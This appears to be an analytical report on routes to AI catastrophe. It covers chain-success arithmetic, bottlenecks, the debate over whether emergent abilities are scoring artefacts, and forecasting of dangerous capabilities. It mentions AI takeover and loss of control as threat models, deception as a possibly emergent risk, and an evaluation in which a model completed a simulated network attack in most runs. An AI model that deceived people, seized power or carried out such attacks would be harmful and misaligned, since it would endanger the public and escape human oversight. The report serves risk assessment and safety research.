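# Gradual and all-or-nothing harm in the proposed routes to AI catastrophe

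## What makes a harm graded or all-or-nothing?

Researchers, companies and governments have described several ways artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to harm on a very large scale. Someone might use an AI system to make a biological weapon. AI agents might break into computer networks or shut down a power grid. AI-written propaganda might sway whole populations, an AI system might seize power, or people might gradually lose their influence over society. Each of these proposed sequences of events is a *route*. On some routes, slightly better AI brings slightly more harm, while on others many improvements may bring almost no harm until one more of the same size brings a great deal. This difference affects how much warning people would get and where to put a *capability threshold*, the level of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

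Harm from online fraud builds up with each victim, so a swindler who fools only half of the intended victims still takes roughly half of the money. The FBI's crime report for 2025, the first to detail losses to AI-related scams, listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 a complaint. Losses from all investment fraud and from romance fraud, which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts at $8.6 billion and $929 million for 2025, build up in the same way.

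A torpedo, by contrast, does serious damage only if it runs at the right depth, reaches the ship and explodes. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo failed repeatedly in the Second World War because it ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit. A torpedo that ran perfectly but did not explode left only a dent. Fixing the depth fault did not make the Mark 14 reliable, because the exploders still failed.

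Harm is *graded* if it rises a little with each small rise in AI capability, so that partial success does partial damage. It is *all-or-nothing* if it stays near zero until every required step succeeds. A *required step* is a stage whose failure makes the whole attempt fail. An attempt's *chain success* is the probability that all its required steps succeed. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system.

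A single scam also depends on a chain of required steps. The message has to reach someone, who has to answer it, believe it and pay, and a victim who hangs up before paying loses nothing. Fraud as a whole is graded because it consists of many separate attempts, each fairly small. Nearly all routes contain required steps, so sorting them by whether they do is not much use. It is more useful to find the point between AI capability and damage at which a small cause has a large effect.

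### Three places where a jump can arise

One such place is the link between capability and steps, where a modest gain in ability may turn a step that nearly always failed into one that usually works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) shows how analysts try to estimate this link. They take a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then pick a task and ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete this step of the attack using a model for which that task is the hardest it can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, and the analysts fill in the rest of the curve. Five points are too few to show whether success climbs steadily or jumps between two neighbouring levels. The benchmark scores themselves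 may also show jumps that aren't real. Researchers speak of an *emergent ability* when scores show an ability as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but some of these jumps may be *metric artefacts*, which the scoring produces while the underlying performance changes smoothly.

Whether a harm is graded or all-or-nothing also depends on how the steps towards it combine. Engineers usually represent this with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the output of an *AND-gate* occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an *OR-gate* occurs if at least one of them does. A sequence of events that ends in an accident is an AND-gate, and so is a sequence of steps that ends in an attacker's success. Success can therefore stay near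 zero even while most of the steps are going well.

The last place lies between success and damage. A ship may survive a torpedo hit that floods one compartment but sink if one more floods. Damage can also begin well before success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, treats each stage of a network attack as either a success or a failure. It describes this as a strong assumption, because an intruder who gets only part of the way can still raise the victim's recovery costs, which the model leaves out. NASA's engineers had the same difficulty with valves that open partially, which fit badly into a diagram of discrete events. An analyst who draws a route as a chain of AND-gates therefore assumes that partial success does no damage, which may not be true. The question is hardest for an AI takeover, where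 the goal is a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power for one actor to dominate all others. An attempt that falls short of it might still kill many people.

The later sections put every route through this same test and ask at which of the three places, if any, the jump lies.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Take 1,000 attempts at something that has ten required steps, each with a success rate of 0.8. After the first step 800 attempts are still alive, after the second 640, after the third 512. By the tenth step 107 remain. To write this generally, let $p_1$ be the probability that the first step succeeds, $p_2$ the probability that the second succeeds *given that the first did*, and so on up to $p_n$. Chain success is then

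$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

This formula repeatedly applies the rule that the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the formula is exact and does not require the steps to be independent. Each probability must, however, be conditional on every earlier step having succeeded, and most problems with using the formula come from forgetting this.

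If all the steps have the same conditional success rate $p$, then $P = p^n$, and the results are rather striking.

| Success rate at each step | Chain of 10 steps | Chain of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 0.8 | 11% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

If an attacker's chance of success at each step of the ten-step chain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, their chance of completing the chain rises by 11 percentage points. A further rise from 0.8 to 0.95 at each step, half as large, adds another 49 points.

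Relative gains multiply across the steps of a chain. If every step becomes 1% more likely to succeed in relative terms (so 0.900 becomes 0.909), the probability that the whole chain succeeds grows by a factor of $1.01^n$, or by roughly $n$%. For ten steps, the increase is 10.5%. This relative increase is the same whatever the starting probability, but the starting probability affects whether anyone would notice it. Over ten steps, the chain's probability of success rises from 0.098% to 0.108% if each step starts at 0.5, and from 34.9% to 38.5% if each starts at 0.9.

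The curve is steep but continuous, so an arbitrarily small improvement in per-step success never produces a sudden leap in the chance of completing the whole chain. For a ten-step attacker, that chance climbs from 10% to 90% over a wide range of per-step success rates, from about 0.79 to 0.99. For a hundred-step attacker, the same climb happens between about 0.977 and 0.999. Someone who tests AI systems only when a new one comes out could easily see failure in one release and success in the next, and call it a jump, even though every point in between was possible. The probability that a single attempt succeeds is graded, even though the attempt itself is all-or-nothing.

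How steep the rise looks also depends on how capability affects success at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI halves the failure rate at every one of ten steps, starting from 50%. The chance of completing all ten then rises from 0.1% to 6%, 26%, 52%, 73% and 85%, a gradual S-curve over five generations.

An October 2026 test of AI agents illustrates this compounding. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents tasks with five levels, where an agent reaches a level only by passing the one before, and let them try again after feedback. Across 17 combinations of model and agent software, the median gain on the second trial was 7.5 percentage points at the second level and only 3.3 points at the fifth, but the median relative gain was 22.5% at the second level and 75% at the fifth. If each level had contributed an equal relative gain, 22.5% over two levels would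 compound to about 66% over five, which is fairly close to the observed 75%. This is only a rough check, because medians do not compound exactly. Individual results are less regular. One agent did slightly worse at the first level on its second trial and still gained 9 points at the fifth, so its improvement must have come from later levels.

Economists know a version of the same formula as the O-ring model of production, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and which shares its name with the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, one failed step ruins the product. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), points out the converse, that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. For example, raising the success rate of one step in a ten-step chain from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.02 percentage points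 to the chain's success rate if the other nine steps stand at 0.5, but 6.3 points if they stand at 0.95. So if an AI developer finds that a new model's effect on one step hardly matters, that result depends on the current state of the other steps as well as on the model.

### When the steps are not equal

In real chains, some steps are more likely to fail than others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well $p^n$ describes language models on long tasks. In theory, a model that has a constant success rate $p$ per step and never repairs a mistake will succeed half the time on tasks of $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. That is about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 693 at 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

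In the experiment, each model received a list of five-letter words with a number attached to each, and on every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy fell as the runs went on. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best performer among those that answered without reasoning first, was completing fewer than half of its runs without error. Part of the decline occurred because models that could see their own earlier errors made more of them. But when the researchers substituted a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below where it had started. This remaining decline matters for chain success, which concerns runs where nothing has yet gone wrong, while the effect of earlier errors matters for a model's chances of recovering. Models that reason before they answer did not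 show that effect, and the strongest of them in 2025, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go. The numbers come from a single arithmetic exercise and will not transfer to anything an attacker does, but it is probably still a mistake to treat every step as equally hard.

#### Bottlenecks

The *bottleneck* is the required step with the lowest chance of success, and chain success cannot exceed that chance. If two steps in another ten-step chain are fixed at 0.05, chain success cannot exceed 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, however good the other eight become. If those eight start at 0.5 and an AI system makes every one of them certain, chain success rises from about 0.001% to 0.25%. That is a 256-fold increase, but 399 in 400 attempts still fail.

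When steps depend on one another, the share that AI can handle can be a misleading guide to its effect, which also depends on how the steps are arranged. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes this point about the tasks in a job.

AI could also improve the bottlenecks themselves. If the other eight steps are certain, raising one bottleneck's probability of success from 0.05 to 0.9 raises the whole chain's from 0.25% to 4.5%. Raising the second bottleneck by the same amount then takes it to 81%, so almost all of the increase comes from removing the last obstacle. A route can therefore look safe for years while AI steadily improves, and then change quickly. The cause lies at the first of the three places, between capability and one particular step.

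Analysts do not agree on how to identify a bottleneck. Murray and colleagues describe earlier work on cyber attacks by Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted any step that takes at least a tenth of the attack's total resources as a bottleneck and measured how far AI reduces the resources it needs. Murray and colleagues prefer to use the probability of success, which they think applies better to other kinds of risk. The two measures can diverge, since a step that takes many resources may be certain to succeed, while one that takes few may almost always fail.

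#### Alternative ways through

An OR-gate, a step that can succeed in any of several ways, helps the attacker. Suppose there are three independent ways, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The step fails only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so it succeeds 49% of the time. Getting into a company's network is a standard example, because either a fraudulent email or unpatched software is enough. Anterola and colleagues warn that an analyst who assigns such a step one small probability, as if there were only one way to do it, will understate the danger.

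This figure depends on the three ways being independent. If they tend to fail together because the same defence stops all of them, it drops towards 20%. If each tends to work only where the others fail, it can reach 60%. The attacker must also be able to try all three, and a failed first try may alert the defenders.

Retrying a step also acts as an OR-gate. The simple formula $p^n$ assumes that one failure ends the attempt. If an attacker can notice a failure and repeat the step once, with the same chance as before, a success rate of 0.8 becomes 0.96. Over ten steps, the chance of completing the chain rises from 11% to 66%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this idea nearly to its limit by breaking a long task into the smallest possible pieces and dealing with errors at each piece before they spread. Without such repair, an even chance of finishing a million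 steps would require a failure rate of about seven in ten million per step. One of the more important facts about a route is whether it allows easy repetition, as software usually does and a fired torpedo does not.

#### Steps that succeed or fail together

If half of all attackers have a skill that lets them succeed at all ten steps of an attack, and the other half lack it and fail at every step, the average success rate at each step is 50%. Multiplying the ten averages gives an overall success rate of about 0.1%. The true rate is 50%, because an attacker who gets through the first step gets through all of them.

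In a less extreme version, the skilled half of attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.95 and the unskilled half with probability 0.05. The average is again 0.5 and the product of the averages is again 0.1%, but the chance of completing the whole chain is 30%. Multiplying gives the right answer if each step's probability is conditional on having passed the earlier steps. Among attackers who pass the first step, 95% are skilled, so the chance of passing the second is about 0.905, and the chance at each later step is close to 0.95. Multiplying these by the first step's 0.5 gives 30%. A single AI system that carries out every step is a natural source of this kind of correlation, since whatever makes it good at one step may well make it good at the next.

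The average success rate of each step gives only a range for the success rate of the whole chain. If ten steps each succeed 80% of the time, and we don't know how their successes are correlated, the chain could succeed anywhere between 0% and 80% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the range is 50% to 95%.

Anterola and colleagues report a gap of this kind from a simulated attack on a company network. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gave an 8.4% chance that the whole chain would succeed. When testers ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the entire chain, it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The margin of error on ten runs is wide, but even its lower end, about 26%, is three times the estimate. Correlated steps may not explain the whole gap, because the phase estimates came from a model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, where the hard parts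 are different, and the paper treats the product of those estimates as a placeholder.

#### The quarrel over multiplying

Some people distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site about reasoning and AI, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers now implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

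The complaint is that people make three mistakes. They set the later probabilities too low because they fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early stages have already happened. They list stages that turn out to be optional, such as the convention fight that Silver had counted as the last stage, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates beforehand. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can push the overall probability towards zero by adding stages. The entry quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who concludes that nobody should reason this way at all.

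That seems too strong, because the product rule is a theorem and all of these errors are in the inputs. A pessimist can also use OR-gates to push the estimate up. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a modest-sounding probability of 0.2, give an 89% chance of disaster. Careful versions of the method have some protection. Murray and colleagues include only the steps that the attack needs, and stop dividing a step when the division would lose more than it gains. They concede that an expert who judges a large step as a whole may be allowing for ways through it that a finer breakdown would miss. It is reasonable to trust the breakdown for finding the bottleneck, to be wary of the final percentage, and to prefer a measurement of the full chain wherever one exists.

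### Expected harm

Chain success concerns one attempt. To get from there to damage, Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both use a product of three terms, which is the route's *expected harm*:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of attempts} \times \text{chain success} \times \text{average damage per success}.$$

AI can increase the number of attempts by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried and letting each of them try more often. It can also make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make each success more harmful, for instance by helping an extortionist set a larger ransom. If it doubles all three, expected harm rises eightfold.

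If 10,000 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of completing the chain, about 100 will succeed, give or take ten or so. Total harm therefore changes smoothly with the chance of success, even though each attempt causes either its full harm or none. With a single attempt there is no averaging, so total harm is also all or nothing.

The formula requires a count of attempts. Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyber attacks, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through knock-on effects, such as disruption of the labour market. For such harms, it may be impossible to say what counts as one attempt.

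### Two neighbouring distinctions

Two other ways of sorting AI risks sound similar to this one but divide the risks differently. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the causal pathways of risks as linear, where one event leads fairly directly to the next, or non-linear, where harm arises from feedback loops, cascades and unforeseen interactions. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex and tightly coupled system combine into a catastrophe even though each part seemed to be working. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control and environmental damage as linear, and gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear.

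Chin's linear pathways can be graded or all-or-nothing, because "linear" here does not mean "proportional". A weapon with six required steps follows a linear pathway and is about as all-or-nothing as a route can be. Environmental damage from data centres is also linear, but it is graded, since Chin describes it as a continuous process with no single event that triggers the harm. Non-linear pathways can also be of either kind. A supply chain that collapses after a minor disruption has a jump between success and damage, while a feedback loop that reduces people's influence slightly faster each year may have no jump.

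Whether a harm is graded or all-or-nothing depends on how it responds to capability, which is separate from how fast it unfolds. If a much better voice-cloning tool reached every swindler within a week, fraud losses might double within the month and still be graded. A team might spend ten years on a weapon that does nothing until its final part works, and the harm would still be all-or-nothing. A single disaster can also combine slow and fast changes. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin offers as a precedent for gradual loss of control, the main US stock indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value vanished along the way. The spread of automated trading that made this possible had taken years. An accumulative risk, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's term for one that builds up through lesser disruptions instead of arriving in one decisive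 event, can also end in a jump when a society that has absorbed many small shocks meets one it cannot absorb.

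## If jumps in test scores come from the scoring, do sudden dangers disappear too?

Language models get better at predicting text smoothly and fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them longer, but their scores on particular tasks sometimes jump suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. The best-known case is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion.

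Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested. If useful abilities can appear unpredictably, dangerous ones can too, and Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception among the risks that might emerge this way.

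### How scoring can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving smoothly and the scoring had hidden it.

Their argument starts from a single token, one of the short chunks of text in which a model writes its answer. In a sum, a token is usually a digit. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters has an average loss per token of

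$$\mathcal{L}(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, and $c$ is a constant. The loss then shrinks smoothly as the model grows, and the probability of getting one token right, $p = \exp(-\mathcal{L}(N))$, climbs gently towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has $L$ tokens and earns a point only if every one is correct. If errors are independent, the expected score is about $p^L$, the same formula as for a chain of required steps. A more lenient marker could count the wrong tokens instead. This is roughly the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and it comes to about $L(1-p)$, which is a straight line in $p$.

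Suppose an answer has five digits and $p$, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average number of wrong digits falls by one each time, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The share of perfect answers rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test with only 100 questions, the 0.2% would probably show up as zero, which makes the later rise look even more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, so the formula is an approximation.

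Scores on multiple-choice questions can jump even without a chain of tokens. The usual scoring method gives a full point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. Four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers marked the answers right or wrong, scores on the problems with longer answers showed the jump. The jump disappeared when they scored the same answers by edit distance. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models performed above chance even under right-or-wrong marking. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the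 answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

Most other models with reported jumps were not publicly available, so for these the researchers used the published results of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps Wei had identified by hand. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth.

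In their last test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported ones. A small network that compresses and rebuilds photographs improves smoothly as it grows, but the ability seems to appear suddenly if one counts only the photographs whose error falls below a fixed cut-off. Networks that recognise handwritten characters also improve smoothly, but they seem to acquire the skill all at once when the scoring requires several correct answers in a row.

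Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that researchers' choices had probably produced the emergent abilities reported so far in language models, not that the models cannot have such abilities. The science committee of the US House of Representatives was less careful. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the 2022 paper.

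Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise small improvements that compound, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they had found the loss improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because many jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require getting a string of tokens right. The multiple-choice example resolves that objection, but not their other one, that a smoothly improving loss had not enabled anyone to predict the model size at which a score would take off.

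### The replies

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei granted that a smooth measure would be very significant if it let people predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On some tasks, even the loss isn't smooth. It has a large kink when models transliterate from the phonetic alphabet.

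In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short part of that training. Barak agreed that many reported jumps are like this, but he didn't conclude that they are all mirages, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require many successes in a row, and one mistake can throw off everything after it. He illustrated this with the chance that every coin in a handful will land heads, which follows the same formula, $p^L$, that Schaeffer and colleagues used to argue that the jumps come from the scoring. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about whether success on all $L$ parts is an arbitrary thing to measure or the thing that matters.

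Another objection is that the scoring doesn't explain every jump. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic said that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, which give partial credit, and even when the model has to make only one prediction.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Later work has mostly supported Tamkin. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even on continuous metrics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an even clearer case, a retrieval problem that a transformer (the standard design for language models) cannot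 solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however its answers are scored.

Sometimes the jump comes from averaging easy and hard questions into one score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that on several tasks, as models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and then better, while on the easy ones they improved, slipped back and then improved steadily. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where the jump would come.

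A newer explanation is that sudden jumps can come from luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did not, with few in between. The share that did well rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size, as is usual, could see several failures and then a sudden success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

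The researchers found the same split in a small real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them performed around or above chance. So a jump can be real for each model while the odds of it shift smoothly. This is a problem for safety testing, because a developer who finds that one model lacks a dangerous skill has learned less than it seems about the next model of the same size. It is hard to say how far this applies to the largest models, since nobody can afford to train them hundreds of times.

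Even the odds changed abruptly in one case. Among the addition models, the successful group appeared suddenly once a model had three layers, or two attention heads (units that work in parallel) in each layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only well above that minimum, so the size at which a single series of models jumps may be a poor guide to the size at which the skill first becomes possible.

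By November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. It is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's inner workings. A jump between capability and steps is therefore possible even with ideal scoring, and the argument that there are no sharp dangers because all the jumps are artefacts rests on a false premise.

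### From test scores to dangers

The argument would have a problem even if its premise were true. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He argued that AI's capabilities, and therefore its potential for harmful use, will grow gradually, and that people who keep testing their systems will have plenty of time to spot problems.

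Ng explains the artefact with a "combination lock" metric, which requires a model to get ten digits right. The chance of getting all ten seems to leap, although the number of correct digits climbs steadily. This is a fair account of the scores, but the lock is a poor example for Ng's conclusion, because a real combination lock opens only when every digit is correct. If a burglar improves from an average of eight correct digits to nine and a half, the gain in digits is modest, but the chance of opening the lock rises from 11% to 60%, whichever measure is used to track progress.

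Researchers can choose how to score a test, but what counts as a working attack depends on the machinery, software and defences the attacker faces. Even if jumps in test scores come from the scoring, whether sudden dangers disappear too depends on what a partly successful attack does in the real world.

The argument holds for fraud. If a tester gives a model a point only when it deceives ten people out of ten, the model's score will stay near zero as it improves and then shoot up. The swindler's takings will rise gradually, because fraud is a matter of degree. The correction that Schaeffer and colleagues propose to the strict score is therefore right in this case, and the jump in the score is no reason to expect a jump in losses.

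A ten-character password is different because nine correct characters usually get an intruder no further than none. Exact match is therefore the right score, and edit distance is misleading. The jump in the score and the jump in the danger have the same cause, since exact match requires every token to be correct, just as an attack can require every step to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump in their image experiments by counting only runs in which every answer was correct. When an attack has the same requirement, the jump between completing individual steps and succeeding overall is real, and smooth progress on each step doesn't remove it. Test scores also have no bearing on a jump between success and damage, such as when a ship sinks because one compartment too many has flooded.

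*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a strict metric but rises steadily under a finer one. The label hardly matters for judging danger. CSET notes that the strict metrics often matter more in practice, because a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. It adds that Schaeffer and colleagues never disputed this.

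CSET's point assumes that the model works alone. A model that gets eight steps out of ten right may be useless by itself but very useful to someone who can do the other two. Scoring the whole task by exact match would then miss a danger that already exists, so using the stricter score is not necessarily more cautious. Testers have to ask who will use the output and which errors that person can fix.

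*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against Ng's kind of reasoning with an example from chess. According to figures it cites from Andy Jones of Anthropic, chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to beat a computer 90% of the time, and ten years later to lose 90% of the time. These figures are not quite consistent, because under the standard Elo formula a swing from a 90% to a 10% expected score takes about 760 points, or some fifteen years at that pace. Either progress was faster in that decade or the percentages are approximate. Still, a steady rise in skill took computers from usually losing to grandmasters to usually beating them in a fairly small part of the history of computer chess.

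The post understates how much the same example supports Ng. Although the rise was steep, anyone who plotted the ratings in the 1990s could have predicted the crossover years ahead.

### What smooth steps can tell in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. If a task is all-or-nothing in the real world, their finding cannot make the jump from failure to success less sharp. But it may make the jump somewhat easier to predict, which would be very useful to anyone who has to prepare defences.

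Suppose that an attack has ten required steps and that a model succeeds at each half the time. It will complete the whole attack about once in a thousand attempts, so a tester who runs the full attack 100 times has about a nine-in-ten chance of seeing no successes. If the next model succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it will still complete the attack in only 0.6% of attempts, and another 100 runs will more likely than not show no successes either. But testing each step 100 times would show a clear improvement from one model to the next, long before the full attack starts to work. The partial credit that Wei thought arbitrary is therefore useful for tracking progress towards a working attack, even though half an attack doesn't do half the harm.

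Some forecasts of this kind have worked. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate, which is smoother than the pass rate itself. Barez and colleagues report a method for predicting jumps directly. Researchers give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and measure how that point shifts with the amount of extra training data. From this they can predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability.

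Looking inside a model might also provide a warning. In experiments on *grokking*, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, the mechanism for the general rule develops gradually while the test score stays flat. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers first studied the finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in earlier versions of the network, which is much easier than recognising it beforehand.

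Schaeffer himself helped to show that a continuous measure does not guarantee a good forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of models on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how closely the results on each question tracked the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer tracked it closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong options, that share fell to 40%. The Brier score did not restore the predictability, although it is continuous and had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. This is because the probability of each wrong answer also changes as models grow, and a forecaster has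 to predict those changes too.

Other work also suggests that specific abilities can be hard to predict. Even in the GPT-4 forecast, performance on single problems could change irregularly while the average rose smoothly, and an attacker may need one particular problem solved. Wei noted that some behaviours can't be predicted even from models trained with half as much computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that accuracy often follows simple trends under controlled conditions but frequently departs from them in realistic ones. Models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely, because later training brings out abilities that the first stage left latent. Better ways of using a finished model can have a similar effect. For example, CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics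 without further training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting performance on specific tasks as a challenge.

All of this assumes that the tester knows the steps. Barak doubts that people can usually break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a person or model has solved it. The smooth measures for arithmetic came after the jumps, as CSET points out, even though digits are about the easiest parts to identify.

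Good data on the steps doesn't settle the chance of completing the chain, either. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reexamines a 2024 test in which Phuong and colleagues divided the task of implementing a research paper into four milestones and started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models from a prepared position at each. Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and the researchers' upper estimate of the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700. But a prepared position may differ from the one a model reaches on its own, and Højmark and colleagues found, also in 2024, that estimates built from milestones can understate success on the full task. Small errors also compound across steps. If a tester forecasts a success rate of 0.8 for each of ten steps and all ten forecasts are off by 0.1 in the same direction, the forecast for the chain is 11%, while the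 true rate is 3% or 35%.

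## Does AI help with biological weapons matter before every step succeeds?

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to choose an agent and plan the attack, obtain the agent, perhaps alter it, prepare it for use, release it, and avoid detection throughout. Anterola and colleagues call these stages ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. In the simplest version of their model, every stage is required.

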